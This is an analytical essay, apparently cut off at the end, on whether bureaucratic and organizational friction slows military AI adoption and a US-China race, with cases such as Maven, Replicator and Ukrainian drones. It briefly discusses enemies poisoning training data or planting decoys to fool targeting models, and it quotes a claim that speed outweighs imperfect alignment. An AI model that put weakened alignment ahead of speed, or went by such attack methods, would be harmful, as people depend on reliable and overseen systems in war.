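# Does Organizational Friction Slow Military AI Competition and Reduce Its Risks?

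## Military AI, organizational friction and the claims in dispute

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, in work that ranges from office routine and logistics to intelligence analysis and weapons. Armed forces usually need years to turn a new technology into a changed way of fighting, and engineering accounts for only part of that time. Organizational friction is the delay and loss caused by an organization's own rules, budgets, culture, data, training and approvals, rather than by limits of the technology. For example, friction includes a year's wait for permission to run a camera model on an army network, but not the model's inability to pick out a tank through smoke.

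Friction can be severe even where no new technology is involved. The US Army set out in 2013 to replace its fitness test of pushups, sit-ups and a two-mile run, and didn't settle on a replacement until June 2025. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) warns that if replacing a fitness test takes twelve years, changing how the Army fights will be harder. Steckler is a former Army aviation officer who served in some of the programs he criticizes.

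Scholars disagree about how delays from organizational friction affect competition between states, chiefly the United States and China. Some think that when militaries adopt AI slowly, the arms race slows too, which would leave time to test systems and negotiate limits. Others think the race continues despite the delays, or that AI will soon remove them.

Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where Congress debates the defense budget openly and officers talk to researchers. Ukraine is the second main source. Outsiders know far less about how Chinese units adopt new software, so arguments about a race between the United States and China often rest on detailed knowledge of only the American side.

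The US Defense Department has also been called the Department of War since September 2025, when President Trump signed the order *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025). Its legal name is still the Department of Defense because only Congress can change a title set by statute (*The Department of War?*, 2025). The House voted for the change in July 2026 (AP, *House votes for Department of War renaming*, 2026) as part of an annual defense policy bill, which Congress had still not finished in mid-November.

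### Three kinds of military AI

In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, defense editor of The Economist, sorts military uses of AI into insight, autonomy and decision support. Sorting by type of system gives a similar result but is more useful for studying delay, because each type faces different obstacles.

Narrow systems do one analytic job, such as finding vehicles in satellite images or drone video. The best-known American example is Maven, a targeting platform that has been in development since 2017 and is now a Palantir product. It has relied mainly on computer vision (software that recognizes objects in images). Such a system needs a great deal of labeled military footage and must run on classified networks, but it doesn't need a factory.

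Autonomy in vehicles and weapons also depends on hardware. Small drones cannot carry the chips and batteries that the better models need, and manufacturers have to build the drones by the hundred thousand. The common form of autonomy in Ukraine is terminal guidance, which keeps a drone heading for the target its pilot chose even if jamming then cuts the radio link. One Ukrainian startup supplies the guidance module for $300 a drone. Steckler cites a March 2025 estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, though precision remains low. Pilots are still necessary, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 in 2025.

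General models are the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The most capable at any given time are called frontier models. Staff officers can use general models to summarize reports, draft orders or compare plans. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction, could do larger parts of the same work. An armed force can buy access to a finished product, but the product tends to produce fluent falsehoods, and the force has to agree with the developer on terms of use.

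The types already overlap. Maven now includes Claude, and an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said it processes 5,000 targets a day, compared with 1,000 with computer vision alone and fewer than 100 before that. These figures come from one official and measure how many targets were processed, not how many were correct.

In the ChinaTalk interview, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, describes AI as a general-purpose technology, one that has many uses but yields its benefits only after many complementary changes, as electricity did. He thinks it is a mistake to look for AI's equivalent of the stealth bomber. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) also compare AI to electricity, and they object that the major theories of military innovation deal with much narrower technologies.

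### From laboratory to routine use

A hypothetical example shows what takes time when a military adopts AI. A small company has written software that scans live video from a surveillance drone and draws a box around anything that looks like a military vehicle. The software works in the laboratory, and the Army wants it in the intelligence section of every brigade.

The company first needs Army footage, because its training pictures look little like a truck under a camouflage net. In 2024 the manager of Project Linchpin, an Army program meant to deliver trusted AI, described the service's data as unlabeled and "spread out all over the place." Some offices are also reluctant to share their data. In an AI strategy issued in January (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth gave offices seven days to justify refusing a data request from the department's chief AI office.

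Someone must then write a requirement, the official statement of what the force needs. This step is slow because many offices must agree and because the people in them have their own preferences. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation center argued against buying more drones because they would take resources away from crewed aircraft. The Pentagon has since abolished its notoriously slow process for joint requirements. Steckler thinks this may have left companies less sure what to build and buyers less sure what to buy.

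Congress funds the Pentagon one year at a time and often line by line. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wanted room to experiment, but the House subcommittee that controlled his funding wanted an account of every line. When Congress misses its deadline, it usually passes a stopgap that continues the previous year's spending, and a new program such as the video tool generally has to wait. In November 2026, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described a growing risk that the Pentagon would spend the whole fiscal year on a stopgap. Funding for large AI projects was also uncertain. The administration had put $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure into a separate package outside regular appropriations, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, and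 House appropriators called that approach "risky and uncoordinated."

After the Army gets funding, it still needs a contract, and the Replicator initiative of 2023 shows how this step can go wrong. The Pentagon promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months but had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main cause. The individual services provided the money and insisted on using their existing types of contract, a committee of the services chose the aircraft, and two offices split the management of one drone. Weak manufacturing capacity also contributed, so the shortfall cannot be attributed to friction alone. Other contracts have produced results faster. SpektreWorks, a small firm, won a $30 million contract for an attack drone in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying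 in combat less than a year later.

Before the video tool can run on a military network, officials responsible for that network must accept the security risk by granting an authorization to operate. Reviews take time, and software used on several networks may need several reviews. Hegseth's strategy lists these authorizations among the "blockers" and calls for reciprocity, under which one part of the department accepts an approval that another has granted. Frequent updates make the problem worse. Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time for a lengthy review of each version.

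Test and evaluation consists of formal trials to establish whether a system works and is safe enough to use outside the laboratory, such as in rain, against plywood decoys or with a school bus in view. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes. Realistic trials require ranges, mock enemies and expert staff, which are all scarce. The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, went from contract to first flight in about a year, then spent six more years in development and assessment before the Navy could operate it. Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, which is possible partly because the drones are cheap enough to throw away when they fail.

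Analysts next need training to learn when to trust a box that the software draws on the screen. Time and the number of course places limit this training. The Army's new course on small drones, for example, lasts three weeks and runs six times a year.

Doctrine, the agreed account of how a force fights, has to settle who acts when an AI tool flags something and what happens when the tool and the analyst disagree. It changes slowly because it affects every unit's habits. Replicator's drones arrived without any doctrine for using them. A defense official told Steckler that during the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, a US warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. This is a single anecdote, and the captain may have been right to wait.

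Even after all this, the tool informs a decision that someone else makes. Pilots recall waiting five minutes for clearance to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. A tool that finds a truck ninety seconds sooner makes little difference if clearance takes an hour.

### Invention, access, fielding, adoption and effect

People who argue about "the race" in military AI often mean different points in this sequence. Invention is the moment the video tool works in the laboratory. Access means that an analyst can open it on her computer. Fielding is the delivery of a working version to the units meant to use it. Adoption means that those units rely on it in their regular work. Military effect is the result in combat or deterrence, such as a brigade finding and hitting more of the right targets or an enemy deciding not to attack.

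Each stage can occur without the next. A company may invent a model but refuse the military's terms; Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over the use of AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In his strategy, Hegseth promises three million personnel access to leading models but concedes that an "AI-first" force requires more than adding AI to existing workflows. The Army fielded Shadow drones to fly alongside its Apache helicopters and kept the program going until 2025, but units left the Shadows behind when they deployed to combat.

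Cases where militaries adopt AI without much effect are harder to establish, but Steckler sees one in the Iran war. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days with Maven's help but, in his judgment, struggled to achieve favorable strategic results. Many things besides AI decide whether a bombing campaign succeeds, so the case shows only that faster targeting was not enough to produce those results.

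When leaders of AI companies compare their work to the Manhattan Project, they mean a race to invent. Hegseth's strategy also describes a race, but it measures progress by deployment speed, usage and mission impact, which belong to the stages after invention. Horowitz warns against treating invention and adoption as the same race. He worries that American companies will lead in breakthroughs while the American government lags in using them, and that China may reach those breakthroughs later but adopt them faster. He offered no measurement of Chinese adoption to support this.

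### Four separate claims

The argument that friction makes military AI less dangerous combines four claims: that adoption is slow, that slow adoption makes a race slow, that a slow race is safer, and that all this will hold as AI improves. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others. For example, brigades could take a decade to adopt the video tool while their governments rush to build data centers.

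The claim that militaries adopt AI slowly has the most direct evidence behind it. Steckler argues for it by building on Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, which ties the speed of adoption to money and organizational change. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, concedes that it has historically under-deployed AI, as Annett and Giordano (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. Doubters answer that generative AI spreads differently from earlier technologies. Their favorite figure, given in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), is the 100 million users that ChatGPT gained within two months of launch. That figure measures consumer access, so it is little evidence of how quickly military units adopt AI.

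Slow adoption of military AI may not mean a slow race. Horowitz supplies part of the case that it does in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, where he argues that AI's general-purpose character will limit the advantage of moving first in most areas, which would weaken the reason to hurry. But his earlier article, *Artificial Intelligence International Competition and the Balance of Power* (2018), raises the possibility that the advantage will be limited because commercial development spreads military uses of AI rapidly, in which case rivals would catch up quickly and the race would not be slow. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) adds that rivals feel pressure to match a capability once a state fields or demonstrates it, and a demonstration can come years before routine use.

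Steckler defends a limited version of the claim about safety. He wants to keep testing and human oversight, because hasty fielding endangers soldiers and careless delegation of lethal decisions could make conflict more likely. But he wants to remove many other barriers because he fears facing an enemy that has adopted AI faster. Hegseth goes much further and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," alignment being the degree to which an AI system does what people intend. He does not support this by comparing the two risks. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) makes a more specific objection about cyber defense, pointing out that defenders who adopt AI late leave flaws open to attackers who adopted it early. Slowness might be safe if both sides were slow, but nothing guarantees that friction slows rivals equally.

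Whether this friction lasts depends on what future systems can do. Those who expect slow diffusion argue that regulation, liability, organizational change and infrastructure will delay adoption however capable the systems are. Others, including former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, expect advanced systems to learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves the question open and suggests that answering it may require seeing whether far more capable systems can overcome these barriers. In the drone-video example, a capable enough agent might label the footage, prepare the security paperwork and draft the training course, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money and a commander would still have to authorize firing.

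## The case that armed forces adopt too slowly for a rapid race

Scholars of military innovation doubt that a state could turn a laboratory breakthrough into military superiority before its rivals can react, as warnings of a rapid AI arms race often assume. They argue that a new technology adds to a state's military power only when its units use it well, which requires changes to budgets, training, doctrine and careers that take years or decades. On this reasoning, a breakthrough in one country gives it no sudden military lead. If rivals don't expect such a lead, they have time to watch and copy, and little reason to rush.

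The history of earlier technologies supports the claim that armed forces take years to change. It gives much less support to the claim about rivals, because innovation scholars study how armed forces change rather than what alarms their rivals. That second claim assumes that governments react to what the other side can already do in the field, and not to its spending, prototypes or promises.

Paul Scharre, an analyst of autonomous weapons, comes close to drawing the full inference. In an interview with Rodriguez, a podcast host, he disputes talk of a spending "arms race" because AI accounts for roughly 1 percent of the US defense budget. He sees instead an "adoption competition" over which side's organizational culture can take up the technology. The budget share is weaker evidence than it looks, because US defense appropriations came to about $1 trillion in 2026, so 1 percent would be about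 $10 billion, and software can matter a great deal without costing as much as ships. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, keep the word "race" but count at least five between the United States and China, and they distinguish the race to integrate AI into national security organizations from the race to innovate.

### Money and organizational change

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, uses two variables to explain who adopts a military innovation and how soon. Financial intensity is the cost of adopting the innovation, which depends on the unit price and on whether a force can build on commercial technology or must pay for purely military technology. Organizational capital is a force's capacity to change itself. Horowitz judges it by how broadly a force defines its main task, how much it spends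 on experiments, and how old it is, since older organizations tend to have more people who can block a change.

Rich states have the advantage when an innovation is expensive but requires little organizational change, because they can buy it and stay ahead. Younger or more flexible forces may overtake an established power when an innovation is cheap but disrupts existing careers and units. Aircraft carriers require both a lot of money and extensive reorganization, and few navies have them.

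The financial variable could either speed or slow the spread of military AI. Commercial development could spread it rapidly, but in the 2018 article that Ding and Dafoe quote, Horowitz also names two conditions that would slow it. The most important military uses might come only from military research, or computing might become so expensive that only the wealthiest states can afford the best systems.

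The organizational difficulty of adopting AI depends on how it is used. A tool that summarizes reports requires little change at a headquarters, while drones that replace crewed squadrons threaten the careers of the people who have to approve them. The theory therefore does not predict a single speed of adoption for military AI, and Ding and Dafoe likewise expect the capacity to adopt to vary by application.

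Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo (2023), in *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare*, illustrate the effect of a shortage of organizational capital with General Gordon Sullivan's attempt to digitize the US Army in the 1990s. Sullivan had to overcome entrenched interests while also supplying troops for operations in Africa, the Middle East and the Balkans, and the change he wanted took another generation. Jensen and his co-authors propose judging AI adoption by whether the services create new kinds of units and command arrangements or only put new code into old ones. Between the world wars, some armies fitted tanks into their old structures, adding them to infantry platoons instead of forming armored units.

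### Diffusion and the electrification of war

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses "innovation fallacy" to mean judging a state's technological power by what it invents. He argues that the states that benefit most from a general-purpose technology are those that spread it most widely, because most of its benefits come from changes in everything around it. In factories, for example, replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after plants gave each machine its own motor and changed their layout, so electric power, which was available to industry in the 1870s, had its full effect on American manufacturing only in the 1920s. This kind of change depends more on having many competent engineers than on having a few brilliant inventors.

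Ding and Allan Dafoe tested whether armed forces followed the same pattern by tracing when particular forces first acquired an electrical capability, first used it in war, and made it standard.

| Application | First acquired | First used in war | In wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | British fleet, 1900 | Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05 | British network, still patchy, 1914 |
| Radio in air forces | 1916–18 | First World War, to little effect | German air force, 1938 |
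| Electric firing of guns in navies | British navy, early 1870s | First World War | Half the British battle fleet, 1914 |
| Electric firing of guns in armies | American miniguns, 1950s | Vietnam War | 10,000 American miniguns, 1960s |

Ding and Dafoe blame the delays on a shortage of skills and on the need to reorganize. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Before radio, bureaucrats on land could not contact a captain at sea. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor, misjudged radio, writing in 1904 that it had "no military usefulness whatever." Fiske had proposed a corps of military electricians in 1890, and the country got one eight years later, during the war with Spain. The Navy also kept losing its best electricians to private companies.

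The delays are real, but these dates reflect more than friction. The German air force had complete radio equipment fifty years after Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves, but there were no airplanes for the first fifteen of those years. The length of a delay also depends a good deal on the starting date, which is uncertain. For electric firing, Ding and Dafoe list the induction motor of 1886 as the complementary invention, although the British navy had introduced electric firing more than a decade earlier.

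If AI takes as long as electricity did, counting from the deep learning advances of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe are careful about this comparison. They have studied one technology closely, and they cite some evidence that newer general-purpose technologies raise productivity sooner than older ones did. They also note that some AI systems, unlike electricity, are autonomous. Such a system might help with its own adoption, whereas an electric motor couldn't help redesign the factory around it.

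### Eight kinds of barrier

Steckler asks what would delay the same process in today's US military, using autonomous drones as his main example. He sorts the obstacles into technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucratic processes, political obstacles, industrial challenges, testing requirements, integration and human oversight.

Pentagon reform would not remove technical problems or some industrial ones, so they are not organizational friction. The best object-detection models that fit on a drone's onboard computer perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. The AI boom is also slowing down one military use of AI. Blue Water Autonomy, a startup that builds unmanned ships, has trouble getting engines because Caterpillar makes the same ones for the generators that data-center companies buy in bulk.

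Politics can keep an old system in service after the military no longer wants it. For more than a decade the Air Force has tried to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on a drone better able to survive electronic attack. The appropriations committees have repeatedly refused because they weren't satisfied with the Air Force's plans for a replacement.

Testing can take even longer. The Army's THAAD missile-defense system went under contract in 1992 and began tests in 1995, but the Army didn't field it until 2008. The manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control had caused the years of failed tests, so rushing caused part of the delay.

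Integration problems appear when a system has to operate alongside the rest of the force. On the Ukrainian front, hundreds of drones and jammers share the same airwaves, and troops often disable their own side's aircraft. Oversight adds human decisions to each mission. Even an ordinary flight by a medium-sized Army drone needs an approved schedule, a risk assessment, a mission briefing and a round of inspections. An armed autonomous drone would also need rules that don't yet exist, such as whether it may fire in self-defense.

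Steckler selected the cases and interviews he uses as evidence, so they show how delay happens but not how often. His main example is autonomous drones, which he considers among the most difficult applications of AI, and he expects software-only tools to be simpler to build and spread. He also thinks a total war with a major power would weaken most of the barriers, so his list applies mainly to peacetime and limited wars.

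### Replicator

Steckler's main example of bureaucratic delay is Replicator, which delivered only hundreds of the several thousand promised drones. But the program began as an attempt to avoid bureaucracy. In 2023, the Biden administration gave it no separate budget line and planned to fund it with money the services already had. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said this would deliver results faster without "new bureaucracy."

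But the services controlled the money, so they were able to insist on their usual contracts. Steckler also suspects that some of the officers who chose the aircraft lacked the technical knowledge for the task.

Most of the drones the program delivered were Switchblades. A Switchblade is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that searches for a target and then crashes into it. It costs roughly $100,000, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. It had also performed poorly in Ukraine because its early tests hadn't prepared it for such heavy jamming.

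The Pentagon has since put groups of related programs under single executives. This should prevent a repeat of the Switchblade's split management, in which one office handled the aircraft and another handled the munition it carried. Steckler doubts this will be enough. A single office has managed the F-35 fighter program since 2001, and the program still ran more than a decade late and $250 billion over its expected cost.

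Replicator supports the claim that adoption is slow, though the Switchblades arrived fairly quickly by Pentagon standards. It gives less support to the claim that slow adoption calms a rival. In 2023, Chinese planners had to allow for the thousands of drones Washington had promised. The shortfall became clear only two years later, and by then China could already have committed money to a response.

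### Apaches and Shadows

The Army's attempt to pair helicopters with drones shows cultural inertia over a longer period. In 2006 an aviation brigade in Iraq teamed drones with Apache attack helicopters. Its commander, A.T. Ball, said success rates rose from 80 percent when the aircraft operated alone to as much as 95 percent when they operated together. The unit kept changing its equipment and methods as it learned, and it treated the drones as combat power in their own right.

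The Army began experimenting again in 2014 with helicopters and drones under one command, but it saw the pairing only as a stopgap while it retired an old scout helicopter. It chose the Shadow, a surveillance drone that crews already knew and that the manufacturer had designed to work with the Apache helicopter. But the Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Its controls fitted badly into the cockpit, so busy pilots also had to deal with technical faults. According to a former Shadow operator, aviation units saw the drone as "just a liability," although infantry units had valued it for surveillance.

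The problems soon became obvious, yet the program went on for about a decade and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Army was still publishing papers praising the concept in 2024, months after announcing the program's end. Steckler blames a culture that promotes people who report success and gives junior leaders no good way to report failure.

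The Army adopted an unsuitable drone, the Shadow, and then refused to give it up. This was not an AI program, but it shows more than resistance to new technology. Inertia can delay a correction as well as the original change, and it can make a force look stronger than it is. A foreign analyst who counted Shadows and read the Army's papers would have overestimated what the pairing could do.

### Against planning for a single breakthrough

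In September 2025 Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to US policy in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, which Vandenbroeck reproduces in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*. They argue that the United States should not build its policy around artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that could match or exceed human thinking. Researchers don't agree on what would count as AGI, so nobody can say when a race to build it would be over. Even a transformative model would still have to be widely adopted, as earlier inventions were. Nicolaus Otto built the modern combustion engine in Germany in 1876, but the American company Ford came to lead the world car market through better production rather than better engines.

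Horowitz and Kahn think China understands this better than the United States does. China's AI Plus Initiative aims for widespread use of AI in particular industries by 2027, and the government wants AI to be part of the country's infrastructure by 2030. Horowitz and Kahn recommend training for American public employees, better government data systems, and billions of dollars in procurement, especially for the Pentagon, but they don't recommend giving up AGI research.

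Horowitz uses similar reasoning in the ChinaTalk interview to answer the fear that China would attack the United States to stop it from reaching AGI first. He doubts all three conditions that would have to hold for such an attack to make sense: that AGI would arrive at a single moment, that reaching it second would be worthless, and that China could see American progress clearly enough to know what to hit and when.

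Horowitz and Kahn's argument about adoption has held up better than their technical judgments. They wrote soon after the release of GPT-5, which they considered a normal advance, and listed shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory among the weaknesses of the best models. Each new generation of models can overturn such judgments, but the claim that organizations need time to use an invention doesn't depend on them. Horowitz and Kahn also cite industry surveys in which 88 percent of AI pilot projects never reached production. Those figures describe companies, though, which can drop a failed pilot far more easily than the Army dropped the Shadow.

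Their advice is hard to reconcile with the idea that slow adoption prevents a race. They call the competition a marathon, but they want the United States to adopt AI faster because China is already doing so. If both governments act on this reasoning, they will race to adopt it.

### Fast niches and slow laggards

Even if armed forces adopt AI slowly on average, a few uses can spread very quickly. Joshi reports that in Ukraine, an average pilot of a small attack drone hits the target perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the time, while the best-trained pilots reach 70 to 75 percent. With AI guidance for the last part of the flight, the rate rises above 80 percent after about 30 minutes of training. He got these figures from operators and developers, who have reasons to be optimistic. Still, Horowitz's two variables explain why this guidance would spread fast, since it is cheap and reduces the training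 a force has to provide.

Scharre expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption in cyberwarfare, where AI needs no trucks, runways or factories. States can also save time by copying. For the war with Iran, SpektreWorks supplied US forces with a cheap attack drone that was reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed.

The dreadnought race is an even more awkward example from the history of electrification. Ding and Dafoe credit electrical communications and range finders with making centralized fire control possible, and fire control was the dreadnought's crucial advance. Britain and Germany competed fiercely to build these battleships before 1914, when electrification still had decades to run. Submarines also spread quickly. The US Navy acquired the first modern one in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets. An AI guidance module may spread more like submarines than like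 electricity.

Ding and Dafoe would answer that a few successful applications do not transform an armed force. Russia was an early leader in electric mines, and in 1904 it became the first country to jam an enemy's radio in combat. Ten years later, at the Battle of Tannenberg, one of its two main armies had only twenty-five telephones. The Germans had access to detailed Russian communications, including marching orders, and captured about 100,000 men. Steckler makes a related point about Ukraine, where the new drones use ideas that American weapons have used for decades. The price and the scale have changed. These replies support the claim that the overall balance of power shifts slowly, but they don't show that states will avoid racing over a particular weapon the way Britain and Germany did.

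Russia's experience also suggests that friction can widen a gap between states. Ding and Dafoe attribute its trouble with electricity to a weak electrical industry, which depended on imported transformers and instruments that the war cut off. They reject general backwardness as the explanation because Russia's submarines compared well with foreign ones. The comparison covers only two countries, and the defeat at Tannenberg had other causes. But if the pattern holds for AI, a state that adopts slowly could fall behind a rival for years and be unable to catch up by spending more, which might well frighten it.

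Horowitz thinks that a state that was falling behind would try to catch up before considering war, particularly against a nuclear power. If he is right, war is less likely, but trying to catch up is still a form of racing. It is unclear whether the United States would be the state falling behind. Steckler believes that China has invested in the means of diffusion that the United States struggles with most, but he gives no account of Chinese units comparable to his account of American ones.

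## The case that AI makes data and human judgment scarcer in war

Horowitz, Ding and Steckler mostly describe friction that delays a technology's arrival in regular use. Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, who studies military technology and international security, expect AI to create more friction after armed forces come to rely on it. They base this on the economics of complements, which are goods that become more valuable when another good becomes cheaper. If the price of bread falls, people buy more bread and want more butter to go with it. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that machine learning has made prediction easier and so raised the value of good data and clear judgment. Both tend to be scarce in war, and an army that adopts AI comes to depend on them more heavily.

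### The four parts of a decision

An earlier version of the argument, Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Suppose a drone films a shape under a camouflage net. The video is data. Prediction is filling in missing information, which includes recognizing images and translating text as well as forecasting. Here it gives a 0.8 probability that the shape is a missile launcher. Judgment is "the specification of payoffs," or deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be. Action is firing or holding fire.

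Lindsay illustrates the difference between prediction and judgment with the decision to take an umbrella. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but the decision also depends on how much a person minds getting wet and how much she minds carrying the umbrella.

The same reasoning applies to the launcher. Suppose a correct strike gains G, a wrong one loses L, and holding fire counts as zero. If p is the probability that the target is correct, firing has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when p is greater than L/(L + G). With G set at 1, a commander might also set L at 1 for a lone vehicle in the desert, which gives a threshold of 0.5. For the same vehicle beside a clinic, she might set L at 9, which raises the threshold to 0.9. An estimate of 0.8 would justify firing in the desert but not beside the clinic. A better model can change the estimate, but people still have to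 set L and G, because those depend on what the government wants from the war and which harms it will accept.

Bad data and bad judgment can do the same damage in this example. Suppose the enemy has planted decoys near clinics, so the system reports a 0.95 probability that a target is real when the true figure is 0.8. The commander expects to gain about half a point from each strike but loses a full point on average. She loses the same amount if the data are accurate but an officer uses the desert value of L beside the clinic and fires at 0.8. Faster prediction allows either mistake to be repeated over more strikes.

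The example also shows a weak point in the argument. The two thresholds lead to different decisions only when p falls between 0.5 and 0.9. A model that was nearly always right and nearly certain would leave few cases in that range, so the choice of L would matter less. Easier prediction therefore makes judgment more valuable only if hard cases keep arising. Goldfarb and Lindsay think they will, because easier prediction creates many more decisions and an intelligent enemy will work to make its targets ambiguous or controversial. Even if a model identified launchers perfectly, people would still have to judge whether destroying them helps to win the war.

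### Which military tasks AI suits

In the 2020 paper, Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by the supply of data and the difficulty of the judgment.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgment** | Logistics and administration: machines have the advantage | Targeting: automation risks hitting the wrong thing |
| **Difficult judgment** | Intelligence and planning: people and machines work together | Strategy and command: people have the advantage |

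A supply office has years of records and broad agreement that spare parts should arrive on time. An autonomous weapon may also be given a clear goal, but with too little data it can fire on civilians or its own side. Intelligence staffs have more reports than they can read, but a change of mission can make many of them irrelevant, and a person has to recognize when that happens. Commanders setting strategy often lack both reliable data and agreed aims.

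The difficulty of the judgment also affects who makes the decision. If a commander can state in advance exactly when to act, one judgment can govern thousands of cases, and authority moves toward the top. Otherwise someone has to judge each case, and authority spreads downward. In medicine, some diagnoses lead to one obvious treatment, while treatment for diabetes or depression varies greatly between patients. Goldfarb and Lindsay think combat decisions are usually more like treating diabetes. They expect junior personnel to need enough political understanding to guide an AI system and enough technical skill to reprogram it when it fails.

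### More complex forces and longer wars

Goldfarb and Lindsay's first prediction is that armed forces using AI will become more complex. Staff will have to connect systems, negotiate access to data, check results and repair faults. Faster and more precise operations also require closer coordination between units, agencies and allies, who may disagree about what matters. Each group that gains a say in a decision can also block it. Decisions may stall, or each office may bargain for its own interests.

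Second, they predict that data and judgment will become targets. An enemy can poison the data that a model learns from or adopt tactics that the model has never seen. It can also attack judgment by spreading disinformation, dividing an alliance, or placing its forces where any strike will cause outrage. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* likewise treats data, algorithms and computing power as targets for cyber, physical and electromagnetic attack. But it concludes that military AI creates no fundamentally new vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks. The consequences of an attack grow, however, because more of an operation depends on the targeted systems.

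Together the two predictions suggest that wars will be long and contested. A quick robotic victory requires the enemy to fight the kind of battle the machines are prepared for, and an enemy who is losing that battle has good reason to start a different one. The force using AI must then find new data and argue again about which targets are worth attacking.

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay adds a political reason. Wars settle disputes partly by revealing how much each side is willing to suffer, and an army of robots reveals little about that. Its opponents may try to find out by attacking civilians, spreading the war to places without robots, or prolonging it. Easier tactical victories could therefore lead to longer wars and more civilian suffering.

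The 2026 war with Iran partly fits the prediction, since faster targeting did not bring the United States strategic success. In *خسارة حرب المستقبل*, an essay on new technology and American military superiority, Scharre (2026) writes that in 39 days Iran fired more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region and destroyed a $300 million early-warning aircraft. Iran still controlled the Strait of Hormuz when he wrote. The fighting paused in April, but in September speakers on ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* said President Trump had restarted the war.

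But the war provides little evidence that AI makes wars longer. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) treats the American failure as part of a longer record of strategic air power failing, with or without AI. Weaker states also attacked bases and shipping long before anyone used machine learning to choose targets.

### The institutions behind automation

Lindsay also argues in his 2023 article that AI succeeds in business because companies work within institutions, meaning the rules that let people cooperate, such as technical standards, enforceable contracts and agreed ways of keeping records. Institutions supply consistent data and stable goals. War tends to break out where shared rules are weak, so AI's success in advertising or ride-sharing is a poor guide to its success in combat.

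He cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles, as a precedent. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from the program's computing panel because he thought nobody could make its software trustworthy. Designers would not know the characteristics of Soviet decoys before the battle, and they could never test the system under realistic conditions. Armed forces normally fix software problems in the field. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

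Lindsay assesses machine learning in war against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell consider favorable to automation. They include well-defined inputs and outputs, large sets of examples, clear feedback, and a task that changes slowly. Lindsay finds that war makes nearly all of them hard to meet. The main exception is tolerance for error, since armies accept many mistakes, but not in nuclear operations or hostage rescues. The need for slow change is a particular problem for people who expect AI to speed up war, because faster fighting would diverge from the models' training data more quickly.

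Lindsay still thinks AI can be useful to armies, because their own institutions and standard procedures make some tasks predictable enough to automate. He expects the best results in logistics, administration, medicine and other work that resembles civilian life. He also expects AI to suit authoritarian repression, because a surveillance state collects abundant data and its rulers may agree on whom to watch. Limits on battlefield AI would not protect people from that repression.

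Lindsay's contrast between orderly commerce and disorderly war is probably too sharp for some weapons. A long war can produce thousands of recordings of similar drone attacks over similar ground, which is the kind of repetition that machine learning needs. The longer wars that Lindsay expects AI to cause could therefore supply some of the data that military AI lacks. The enemy would keep changing its tactics, but not every change would make earlier recordings useless.

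### Models that plan and weigh options

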